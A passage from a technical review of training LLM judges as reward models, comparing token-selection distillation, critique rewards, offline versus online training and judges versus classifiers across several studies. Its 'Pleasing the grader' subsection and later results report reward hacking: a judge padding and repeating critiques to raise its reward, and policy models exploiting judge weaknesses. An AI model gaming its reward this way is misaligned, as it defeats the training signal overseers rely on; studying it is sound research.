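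Hong and colleagues found that it is better to learn from only some of the tokens. They choose these by entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability:

entropy shift = student's entropy − teacher's entropy

In the example the shift is 0.64 − 1.09 = −0.45, because the explanation spread the teacher's probability more evenly across the criteria. If the teacher had instead put 0.98 on "accuracy" and 0.01 on each of the others, the shift would have been +0.53. Within each trace, the team drops the 70% of tokens with the highest shifts and trains on the rest. The team reasons that the judge is likely to memorise a word when the teacher puts nearly all its probability on it, and that spreading the probability over several alternatives conveys the idea behind them.

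| | Outcome reward | Self-distillation, all tokens | Self-distillation, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, overall | 76.1 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, overall | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 30B, RM-Bench chat | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| 30B, RewardBench 2 factuality | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| 30B, RewardBench 2 maths | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| 30B, RewardBench 2 safety | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |

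The overall scores are averages of the RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 scores. Self-distillation helped most on tasks the team calls subjective, where much depends on choosing the right criterion. They count factuality among these, which is debatable. Outcome rewards were still better for maths and safety on RewardBench 2.

The choice of tokens mattered, since the larger judge scored 79.6 after dropping 70% of them at random and 79.2 after dropping those with the lowest shifts. The explanation about memorising is less certain. At both kept and dropped tokens, the teacher's criteria were closer to the annotator's than when the team gave the teacher an explanation written for another pair. The dropped tokens therefore carried useful information too, and the benchmark scores are the evidence for dropping them. Hong and colleagues found that training on selected tokens left the judge with a wider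 range of criteria, but they did not test whether its reasons were sounder.

### Pleasing the grader

Once a second model scores the reasons, the judge may learn to raise its score from that model without reasoning well. This happened during the development of RM-NLHF. The team first measured only how many of the human arguments a critique contained, and the judge learned to make as many arguments as it could. Its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. F1 discourages this padding, but late in long training runs with F1 and MetaRM, the judge began repeating the same critique over and over. The critique reward rose while the verdict reward declined. The team then instructed the grader to check for repetition first.

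STEP-GRM guards against reward hacking by hiding the verdict from the classifier and testing the judge against human explanations instead of the classifier's labels. The tests show that the judge learned more than how to agree with the classifier. But a frozen classifier keeps its mistakes throughout training, and 500 training steps may be too few for a judge to learn to exploit them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the classifier doesn't rule out reward hacking.

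Another objection is that grading critiques with a language model is circular, since the grader may have the same blind spots as the judge. Human critiques make the grader's task easier, because it only has to compare two texts. The RM-NLHF team tested this on a small sample of 49 critiques that they had labelled themselves. When GPT-5-mini judged on its own whether a critique was correct, it agreed with their labels 49% of the time. When it compared the critique's core arguments with those in a human critique, agreement rose to 86%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement rose from 73% to 92%.

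The evidence for the multiplied reward is that two graders, a Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1, gave almost identical consistency scores to a range of judges. This shows that the choice of grader matters little, but both graders could be making the same mistakes. The objection applies more strongly to STEP-GRM than to the methods based on human critiques, because people contribute only its preference labels. Its reasons, criteria and other labels all come from Qwen3.5.

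Human critiques are expensive. But Binghai Wang and colleagues, who proposed the multiplied reward, argue that annotators choose more carefully when they must give reasons, and that listing the reasons separately is little extra work. They don't think language models can replace the annotators yet, because even the best models found only about 40% of the human reasons. Some of the shortfall may come from the annotators, whose short explanations leave out things a careful judge would mention. The RM-NLHF team points out that annotators from another region or culture might also give different reasons. Still, short human explanations were surprisingly useful. When Hong and colleagues replaced them with rubrics by Claude Opus 4.8 that were almost eight times as long, the smaller judge's score fell from 79.0 to 77.7.

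Even with a perfect grader, an added reward can change which judge is optimal. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time with an average critique score of 0.2, and another is right 76% of the time with an average critique score of 0.6. Under EnGRICH's reward with λ at 0.5, the first earns 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 on average and the second earns 0.76 × 1.3 = 0.99, so training would favour the less accurate judge. Li and colleagues note that a right verdict always earns more than a wrong one on the same pair, but that maximising the combined reward is not the same as maximising accuracy.

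Lowering λ to 0.05 would put the more accurate judge ahead again, by 0.81 to 0.78. In RM-NLHF, however, a smaller λ has less effect than this suggests, because standardising cancels the size of the bonus when all the verdicts in a group are right, as it did with Think-J's format deduction. EnGRICH subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so a small λ keeps the bonus small.

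## Does offline training before reinforcement learning make a better judge?

Researchers usually add an offline stage to teach the judge a readable format and to give reinforcement learning better reasoning to strengthen. It may also help with pairs that the judge almost always gets wrong. If the judge is right about a hard pair 5% of the time, a group of eight traces has only about a one in three chance of containing at least one right verdict. If the judge is right 20% of the time, that chance rises to about five in six.

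The last benefit is probably smaller for judges than for models learning maths. A model that can't solve an equation may fail a thousand times in a row, but a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. A judge fails in every trace mainly when it has a consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer response.

An offline stage also has risks. A judge trained to imitate thousands of traces may produce less varied reasoning, which leaves fewer alternatives for reinforcement learning to compare. It may also copy its teacher's mistakes, including bad reasons for right verdicts. An outcome reward will then reinforce those reasons because it depends only on the verdict.

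Several teams have tested this by training the same judge from different starting points. In these experiments, "no offline stage" means the model had no earlier training on judging. The starting models are all chat models, which have already had plenty of other training.

### The same judge from different starting points

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on HelpSteer2-Preference from three starting points: the plain chat model, a model first trained with SFT on 707 full DeepSeek-R1 traces, and a model first trained with SFT on only the closing explanations from those traces. The table shows RewardBench scores after reinforcement learning.

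| Offline stage | Overall | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 86.8 | 71.8 |
| SFT on full traces | 78.7 | 85.1 | 67.5 |
| SFT on clipped traces | 84.1 | 90.3 | 77.8 |

The clipped traces raised the score by 3.3 points and the full ones lowered it by 2.1, although both used the same pairs and teacher. Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement either way. Online training alone added 22 points to the untrained Llama's score of 58.8, which it got when writing reasons before its verdict. DPO also benefited from the clipped traces, scoring 83.2 with them and 79.1 without any SFT stage.

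The 84.1 score comes from one of the repeated rows described earlier, where GRPO and Reinforce++ have identical scores. If that score is from Reinforce++, the comparison changes the algorithm as well as the starting point.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, an overlapping team (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried more kinds of offline stage. They wanted a judge that ignores irrelevant features, such as an invented citation or a note that 90% of people prefer one response. They ran SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with about 100 traces for each of 12 biases, then GRPO on preference pairs that included such features. For comparison, they skipped the SFT stage, changed the model that wrote the traces, or trained the judge to give verdicts without reasons.

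The first column of figures averages scores on the preference benchmarks RewardBench, JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RMB. A verdict counts as correct only if it is right with the two responses in both orders. The last column gives the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong after the team added a misleading feature, so lower is better.

| Training | Average | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Lost to bias |
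|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 37.1 | 45.8 | 26.9 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's traces | 55.6 | 41.4 | 49.9 | 26.4 |
| GRPO | 60.6 | 49.1 | 58.0 | 12.7 |
| SFT on verdicts alone, then GRPO | 58.2 | 45.4 | 51.0 | 14.3 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces, then GRPO | 60.1 | 42.3 | 60.8 | 12.1 |
| SFT on Gemini 2.0 Flash's traces, then GRPO | 61.1 | 40.6 | 59.8 | 14.1 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's traces, then GRPO | 62.4 | 49.7 | 59.3 | 10.8 |

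Zhou and colleagues conclude that starting with a teacher's reasoning works better than starting with verdicts alone, and the averages support this. But starting with verdicts alone was worse than having no offline stage, so it is a weak baseline. Compared with GRPO alone, R1's traces lowered the average slightly, Gemini's raised it slightly, and GPT-4o's raised it by 1.8 points. Changing the training data had about as large an effect. A judge trained in both stages without the bias examples averaged 64.3, although it lost 20.7% of its correct verdicts to bias.

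The judge trained offline on verdicts alone scored 7 points lower on RM-Bench than the judge with no offline stage. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it explored reasoning less effectively during GRPO and behaved more like a classifier. This result is the clearest sign that an offline stage can narrow what a judge later samples.

Wu and colleagues' Fast-Slow judge also learned quick verdicts first, but this improved its later reasoning. A likely reason for the difference is that Wu and colleagues used separate prompts for quick verdicts and reasoning, so learning one did not replace the other. They also started from Qwen3, which already had a reasoning mode.

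### When the teacher is also the standard

Offline training should help most when the judge can learn from the reasoning of the evaluator it has to match. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 judges that learn to predict the scores gpt-oss-120b gives to single responses. They trained some judges with SFT on about 164,000 of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces and then with GRPO, and others with GRPO alone. Both groups had the same starting models, label source and reward, but the judges with an SFT stage had more training in total.

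The team measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 89.34 with the SFT stage and 85.99 without it, and the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.94 with it and 85.10 without. If alpha uses squared differences between scores, as is usual for numerical ratings, SFT reduced the larger judge's disagreement by about a quarter and the smaller one's by about 6%. The test set has only 738 examples, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

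The larger gain is also uncertain, because the same figure of 85.99 appears elsewhere in the paper for an 8-billion-parameter judge that learned from shorter traces. This may be a coincidence, but if someone copied the number into the wrong table, the true gap is unknown. According to the paper's text, though, the judges without SFT did agree less with gpt-oss-120b and were much less useful for training policy models, which the next section covers.

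The shorter traces came from running gpt-oss-120b at lower reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort of the teacher | Average length of the judge's reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 85.99 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.34 |

The judge trained on the shortest traces did worse than the judge with no SFT stage. If it went through GRPO like the others, then reinforcement learning did not make up for the poor start, and the judge's reasoning stayed short.

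Longer traces helped here but hurt Think-J, possibly because of the difference in the amount of data. Huang and colleagues trained a Llama model without a reasoning mode on 707 traces, while Liu and colleagues trained models that had a reasoning mode on more than 200 times as many. A few hundred long traces may teach a model to write at length without teaching it to reason well.

Distillation, which means SFT on another model's traces, helped much less for Raychev and colleagues. Their judges also had to match a larger model's labels, in this case those of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 that the team had trained on Reddit votes and that gives verdicts without reasons. But the traces came from an ordinary Qwen3-32B without that training. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the labels.

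| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| STaR, using the judge's own traces | 60.7% |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

Distillation probably trained the judge to reproduce the ordinary Qwen3's story preferences, which may differ a good deal from those of Reddit voters, whereas GRPO directly rewarded agreement with the labels. But all these methods started from the same untrained model, and Raychev and colleagues did not run GRPO after distillation. So GRPO worked well without an offline stage, but it is unknown whether adding one would have improved it. They say their comparison of training methods was not exhaustive.

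Most preference labels come from people, and nobody has recorded their reasoning at length. A developer who distils traces from a strong model and then trains on human labels is therefore closer to Raychev and colleagues' situation than to Liu and colleagues'.

### What reinforcement learning adds after the offline stage

How much the online stage helps also varies widely. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. Each row uses a different measure, so only the gains are worth comparing, and only roughly.

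| Judge | Offline stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-J, Llama-3-8B | 707 traces | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | About 1,200 traces | 55.6 | 62.4 |
| STEP-GRM's baseline, Qwen3-4B | 20,000 traces | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| Search-relevance judge, 32B | 150,000 traces | 59.4 | 80.9 |

Reinforcement learning added about 7 points after the small offline stages. It added only 0.7 points to the average of RewardBench and RM-Bench for Chen and colleagues, who had first used SFT on 20,000 evaluations by a model about 100 times the size of the judge. These three rows suggest that reinforcement learning improves a judge less after a thorough offline stage.

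Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO improved their distilled judges mainly by making malformed outputs rarer. That took a lot of compute for a formatting fix, about 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours by their figures, compared with about 160 to 240 for SFT. Asking the judge again whenever its output is malformed would solve much of the same problem, although it wouldn't stop the judge from wasting tokens on endless repetition.

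The search-relevance judge doesn't fit the pattern. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (Zeng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for the search engine of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. The judge uses the company's rules to rate how well a post answers a query, on a five-level scale from −1 to 3. Human annotators supply the labels. The judge doesn't compare responses, but its training is much the same. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces, and the team kept those that ended in the right rating.

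SFT on 150,000 of these traces gave 59.4% accuracy, and SFT on 500,000 gave only 63.1%. Yet the same model reached 78.6% when it learned from 200,000 labels without reasoning. Zeng and colleagues explain that writing out several steps gives the judge more chances to make errors, and that SFT can't correct them. Another likely reason is that SFT mostly teaches the judge to reproduce R1's prose, because the rating makes up only a few of the hundreds of tokens in a trace. The GRPO reward, by contrast, depended only on the rating.

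GRPO after the smaller SFT stage raised accuracy to 80.9%, 2.3 points higher than training on labels alone. On a separate test of rare queries, the full pipeline scored 77.0%, slightly below the 77.7% from training on labels alone. Both approaches used 200,000 labelled examples.

Even so, Zeng and colleagues had a good reason to keep the SFT stage. Their judge must work through three steps and give a provisional rating after each, and in early experiments without SFT it often failed to follow these instructions. Zhou and colleagues' judge, which had a simpler format to learn, improved a great deal with GRPO alone. The case for an offline stage is therefore stronger when the trace needs an elaborate structure.

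A format reward can still be useful after SFT. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, the judge's score fell from 79.7 to 77.9 on RewardBench and from 49.7 to 42.9 on JudgeBench, but rose slightly on RM-Bench and RMB.

### Choosing pairs by the judge's success rate

An offline stage can also help developers choose examples for the online stage. Chen and colleagues, for example, kept only pairs that the fine-tuned STEP-GRM judge got right in two to six of eight attempts.

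Such pairs rarely produce the unanimous groups that waste computation in GRPO. If p is the judge's success rate on a pair, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong verdicts is:

P(mixed) = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is over 99% at a success rate of 50% and still 90% at 25% or 75%, the limits of Chen and colleagues' range.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A pair that the judge gets right 95% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing the filter. A pair that it gets right 75% of the time has a 37% chance of failing the filter, because the judge will often succeed in at least seven attempts.

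Zeng and colleagues used 64 attempts per example and kept a much wider range of examples. They dropped those that the judge rated exactly right at least 63 times, and those where it made even the coarser distinction between relevant and irrelevant correctly no more than twice. They consider the easiest examples useless for training, and suspect that many of the hardest have wrong labels or posts with too little content to judge.

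But the filter can't distinguish a wrong label from a hard case. If the judge always prefers the longer response, it will fail on every pair in which the shorter one is better, and these are the most useful pairs for training it. The measurement also goes out of date, because pairs that were hard at the start become easy as the judge improves.

Filtering makes more sense after SFT than before it, because an untrained judge may fail by not giving a readable verdict, and its success rate would then partly measure formatting. Neither team reports a comparison with unfiltered data, so the effect of filtering is unknown. Chen and colleagues got only a small gain from outcome rewards after filtering, so a good mix of right and wrong traces is evidently not enough for a large improvement.

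### Offline and online training as alternatives

In Think-J, Huang and colleagues used DPO and GRPO as alternatives after the SFT stage, so their results aren't evidence that DPO should come before GRPO. By default, they report whichever worked better. On HelpSteer2-Preference, online GRPO scored 84.1 and offline DPO 83.2 with Llama, and 85.3 and 83.3 with Qwen2.5-7B.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared offline and online training more systematically, although they trained models to answer questions, not to judge. In all their runs, the model learns from responses written by a copy of itself. In offline training, the copy never changes. Online training replaces the copy with the model's latest version after every update, and semi-online training does so less often, for example after every ten updates.

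They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with checkable answers and, separately, on ordinary requests, with a classifier supplying the rewards. Math500 and NuminaMath in the table are maths tests. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often GPT-4 prefers the model's responses to those of a fixed opponent.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
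| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Fresh responses mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO, but they didn't have to be completely fresh. Replacing the copy of the model that writes the responses only once every 100 updates gave 58.9 on Math500, as good as any other method. It also lets many machines write responses in parallel between replacements. On ordinary requests, however, training with an interval of 100 updates was too unstable.

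The maths experiment is closer to judging. For DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues paired a right answer with a wrong one and skipped problems whose answers were all right or all wrong. A judge could learn from right and wrong verdicts in the same way. Among the judges, Think-J's repeated offline training is the most similar, and it helped on only one of its two datasets.

The gap between offline and online training is also smaller in Think-J than in maths. This may be because Think-J's critic generates an opposing trace for every pair, while offline maths training has to skip problems that the model always or never solves. The two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

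Online training can also narrow what a model samples. During maths training, the model's next-token choices became much less varied, as measured by entropy, in the online and semi-online runs. The offline run showed no such fall, but its responses all came from the unchanged copy, so a fall would not have shown up in the measurement. Lanchantin and colleagues tried rewarding variety directly and found it hard to keep entropy stable. A judge that skips the offline stage may therefore still end up with a narrow range of reasoning.

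### DPO first, then GRPO

None of the judges described so far was trained with DPO on whole traces and then GRPO. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this sequence in *METIS-SPECS* on a model that answers questions about images. They argue that SFT makes a model imitate particular solutions, which limits what it explores later, and that the offline stage should teach only the form of a good answer.

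They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and proceeded in four steps:

1. Train a copy of the model briefly with GRPO.
2. Have this copy write the chosen responses, and use the original model's responses as the rejected ones. Both must reach the right answer, but the rejected ones have faulty formatting.
3. Train the original model on about 9,000 of these pairs with DPO plus an SFT term, the same combination of losses as in Think-J.
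4. Train the result with GRPO.

This pipeline averaged 50.0 over five benchmarks, compared with 47.7 when SFT replaced DPO before GRPO. The copy from the first step, which had no offline stage and only a brief run, averaged 47.9. In this experiment, DPO before reinforcement learning added about 2 points, while SFT apparently added nothing.

The source of the DPO pairs mattered as well:

| Pairs used for DPO | After DPO | After GRPO |
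|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses by a 32B model | 42.9 | 46.4 |
| Chosen responses by a 72B model | 44.9 | 49.0 |
| Chosen responses by the original model | 45.1 | 48.8 |
| Chosen responses by the GRPO-trained copy | 47.3 | 50.0 |
| Pairs differing in both correctness and formatting | 47.7 | 48.7 |

Larger teachers did worse than the model's own GRPO-trained copy, which recalls Mahan and colleagues' view that a judge learns best from traces it could have written itself. More surprisingly, the pairs in the last row, which also contrasted right and wrong answers, gave the best model before GRPO but not after it. Although the differences are small, they suggest that developers shouldn't choose an offline checkpoint by its score alone, because the best judge at that point may improve less during reinforcement learning.

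The result may not carry over to judges. Think-J's DPO pairs contrast right and wrong verdicts, so they resemble the pairs in the last row. DeCert's pairs, in which both traces reach the same correct verdict, are closer to the ones that worked best, but the traces differ in the quality of their reasons rather than in their formatting. Sun and colleagues stopped after DPO, so a natural next experiment would be to continue training their judge with GRPO and compare it with a judge that had only SFT before GRPO.

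## How trained judges compare with classifiers, on benchmarks and as sources of reward

The preference pairs that train a generative judge could also train a Bradley–Terry classifier, which is simpler to build and needs much less compute to run. Developers usually compare the two by benchmark accuracy. This is reasonable if the model will only rank finished responses, but accuracy is a poor guide to which model gives better rewards.

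### The same pairs, used both ways

Huang and colleagues trained classifiers and Think-J judges from the same chat models on the same two datasets. They also trained judges to give a verdict without reasons. The table shows RewardBench scores.

| Starting model and data | Classifier | Verdict without reasons | Think-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 79.7 | 72.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2-Preference | 83.9 | 54.6 | 84.1 |
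| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 79.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 83.5 | 85.3 |

Think-J beat the classifier in every row, but its lead with Llama on HelpSteer2-Preference was only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. In that comparison, the classifier scored higher on reasoning (91.8 to 77.8), while Think-J scored higher on safety (90.3 to 81.2). Think-J also has a slight advantage throughout because the team reports whichever of its offline and online versions did better.

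Think-J's 8-point lead over the classifier with Qwen is weaker evidence against classifiers than it looks. More than half of it comes from the reasoning category, where the classifier scored 61.4 and Think-J 80.4. The Llama classifier scored 91.8 in that category after training on the same pairs, so the low score is probably specific to the Qwen run. Written reasons can't explain most of the gap, since the Qwen judge that gave only verdicts scored 83.5. Reading both responses together may have helped that judge, although a Llama judge trained the same way scored barely above chance.

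The amount of training data can matter more than the choice of method. A 7-billion-parameter classifier in *Nemotron-Cascade* scored 92.0 on RewardBench after training on 82,000 pairs, while the 32-billion-parameter Think-J judge scored 90.5 after training on about 9,800. Training raised Think-J's score from 68.3 to 79.8 on RM-Bench, and by less on RewardBench, where the untrained model already scored 86.5.

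Judges also outperformed classifiers in other experiments on equal data. BTPO beat a classifier in all twelve of its comparisons, and IRPM beat one by 5.5 points, although that classifier may have been a weak baseline.

### Training on noisy labels

Huang and colleagues tested how well each method copes with bad labels by training classifiers and Think-J judges separately on each of their four HH-RLHF quality groups. The classifier matched or beat Think-J on the two cleaner groups, but on the two noisier ones its accuracy dropped sharply, even below random guessing, while Think-J's stayed fairly stable. The team shows these results only in a chart, without exact figures.

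A classifier that scores below chance has still learned something from its labels. In the earlier Fudan experiment, GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the labels on the 500 pairs with the lowest score gaps. A model that fits such labels will do badly on a benchmark with correct ones. Think-J probably did better because it learned less from the bad labels. It started as a chat model that could already tell good answers from bad ones, and its SFT examples were clean. In the online version, a label also has no effect if all the judge's traces reach the opposite verdict.

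This resistance is useful when the labels are wrong, but it would be a drawback when they record a real preference that the chat model doesn't share, such as a company's wish for very short answers. The test may also have been harder on classifiers than ordinary noise would be. The pairs were grouped by classifier scores, so the noisiest group contains those whose labels other classifiers contradicted. Adding random errors to clean data would be a fairer comparison.

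### Why RewardBench and RM-Bench rank the models differently

How finished systems compare depends heavily on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues tested their STEP-GRM judges against many other models, and the table shows the larger judge and three of those models. The two columns on the right give scores for RM-Bench's maths and code categories. Random guessing scores 50 in every column.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench reasoning | RM-Bench | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench code |
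|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork classifier, 27B | 93.8 | 96.1 | 67.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 |
| ArmoRM classifier, 8B | 90.4 | 97.3 | 67.7 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| RM-R1 judge, 7B, from a DeepSeek reasoning model | 80.1 | 87.0 | 72.4 | 83.9 | 56.2 |
| STEP-GRM judge, 8B | 87.2 | 83.4 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 64.2 |

The classifiers do extremely well on RewardBench's reasoning category, which also consists of maths and code, but score close to chance on RM-Bench. The most likely reason is that an answer's layout can reveal the winner in RewardBench's maths pairs but not in RM-Bench. A classifier that had learned to recognise the style of good solutions would show this gap. The judges can work through the problems, and their scores on the two benchmarks are closer together.

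Both classifiers in the table date from 2024, and Chen and colleagues left out the later Skywork-Reward-V2 family. One of its 8-billion-parameter classifiers scored 86.5% even on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, so classifiers need not rely on style. Another came within about a point of Wu and colleagues' judge of the same size, but it learned from about 26 million pairs, compared with the judge's 20,000. Judges seem to get more from a small set of labels, though classifiers can nearly catch up when trained on a very large curated set.

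### What each score costs

In Wu and colleagues' tests, a reasoned verdict took about 200 times as long as a quick one. The extra time accumulates in reinforcement learning, where every sampled response needs a score. The most thorough reasoning judge trained by Liu and colleagues wrote 982 tokens on average, so judging a group of eight responses takes almost 8,000 tokens per prompt. The team trained each policy model on 32 A100 GPUs and ran the judge on another 32. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 GPU-hours, half of them for judging.

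Pairwise judging takes even more compute, since a group of eight contains 28 pairs. On the same hardware, it made training about six times slower. Because of such compute demands, Liu and colleagues limited their reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters, while their score-only judges went up to 14 billion. With a fixed compute budget, a developer may have to choose between a small judge that reasons and a larger one that doesn't.

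### Answer-only judges that trained better policy models

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues reported that the more accurate judge was usually the worse source of reward. Their reference evaluator was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained on Reddit votes. It gives its verdict without reasons, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. They trained the smaller Qwen3 judges on its labels for about 21,800 other pairs.

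Some of these judges were trained with SFT to output only the verdict, and the others were trained with GRPO, without an offline stage, to reason first. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference evaluator more often.

Each judge then provided the preferences for training a policy model with online DPO. The policy model wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The preferred story became the chosen text, and the pair was dropped if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the reference evaluator compared the policy model's latest stories with others.

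The team turned these comparisons into Elo ratings, the chess version of Bradley–Terry scores. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The table shows the Elo lead of the best policy model trained with an answer-only judge over the best one trained with a reasoning judge.

| Policy model | Judge | Lead for the answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
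| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. Its average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. But the intervals account only for variation from sampling comparisons. Each setting had one training run per judge, so repeating the runs could change the gaps.

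Policy models trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak ratings by the end of training, by 130 points on average compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy model, the judge's rating of the stories kept rising between steps 320 and 460, while the reference evaluator's rating fell from 803 to 502. By then, training with an untrained reasoning judge had produced a better policy model, rated 542.

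More judge training didn't always help either. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 steps of GRPO and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy model. This is a single comparison between neighbouring checkpoints, so the result may be due to chance.

The size of the judge mattered at least as much as whether it reasoned. With a 4-billion-parameter policy model, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. In the team's fitted summary, each doubling of an answer-only judge's size was associated with a 136-point gain in the average of a run's five best ratings. Answer-only judges led reasoning judges by 107 points on the same measure. Because answer-only judges write so little, a developer can often use a larger one.

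### How an accurate judge can give bad rewards

Accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, but the judge's effect on a policy model also depends on which mistakes it makes. Suppose two judges are each right about 80% of story pairs. One makes its mistakes at random, so they mostly cancel out and only slow the training. The other is wrong whenever the worse story has a twist ending. A policy model trained with the second judge will learn to write twist endings, which makes such pairs more common and the judge less accurate than it was on the benchmark.

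Raychev and colleagues make a similar argument from the DPO gradient. Reversing the label of a pair changes the update by an amount that depends on the pair, so two judges with equal error rates can move a policy model in different directions. Judges also differ in which pairs remain after each is checked in both orders. They didn't have the data to test whether either effect caused the results.

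Another possible cause they suggest is that GRPO rewarded only the final verdict, so a reasoning judge may have learned reasons that worked for human-written stories but failed on the policy model's. This explanation is also untested. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two types of judge also had different training methods.

### Does the advantage depend on the reference evaluator?

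The study's most serious limit is that no person judged the final stories. The ratings came from one trained model, so a high rating does not necessarily mean good writing. When the judge and policy model each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy snapshot began with the same line. All the trained judges were Qwen3 models working on creative writing, so the result may not hold for other models or tasks.

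Raychev and colleagues checked two settings with a different judge, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It preferred the stories from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons (17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges). They call the check inconclusive, and it does not establish which side is better.

The answer-only side did worse under the second judge than its Elo leads imply. Its leads of 135 and 269 points in those two settings correspond to winning about 69% and 82% of comparisons. Under the second judge, it won 42.5% and 62.5%, with 95% intervals whose upper limits are 57.8% and 75.8%. Elo ratings fitted to many opponents don't predict one match-up exactly, and the second judge used different criteria. Still, at least part of the advantage seems to be specific to the reference evaluator.

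### Distilled reasoning judges that did better

Seven months earlier, Liu and colleagues had found the opposite. Their reference evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, reasons at length before giving a score. Besides the distilled reasoning judges described earlier, they trained answer-only judges, which predict the score directly. They then used both kinds to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B chat models on general requests.

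With answer-only judges, most policy models eventually received the highest possible score from the judge that trained them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

For policy models trained with distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. These models scored highly by exploiting weaknesses in the judges, not by giving better answers, so the experiment shows only which judges trained a policy model to satisfy the reference evaluator.

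A judge's agreement with the reference evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, on fixed examples did not predict how gpt-oss-120b scored the policy models trained with that judge. The table gives each judge's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how those scores changed.

| Judge | Agreement | Score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.82 | Fell later in training |
| 14B, answer-only, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell later in training |
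| 4B, reasoning, GRPO alone | 85.10 | Fell later in training |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO alone | 85.99 | Fell later in training |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.34 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, and one with nearly the lowest succeeded. The rubrics in the second row, which were lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request, improved the judge's agreement but didn't stop the decline.

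A 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate the reference evaluator's reasoning also led to a decline, though a milder one than its answer-only counterpart did. Judges trained on shorter reasoning did worse than those trained on the full version. The main result also held in a smaller test of pairwise judging. The answer-only judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%, and only the policy model trained with the reasoning judge kept improving when gpt-oss-120b evaluated it.

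### Can both studies be right?

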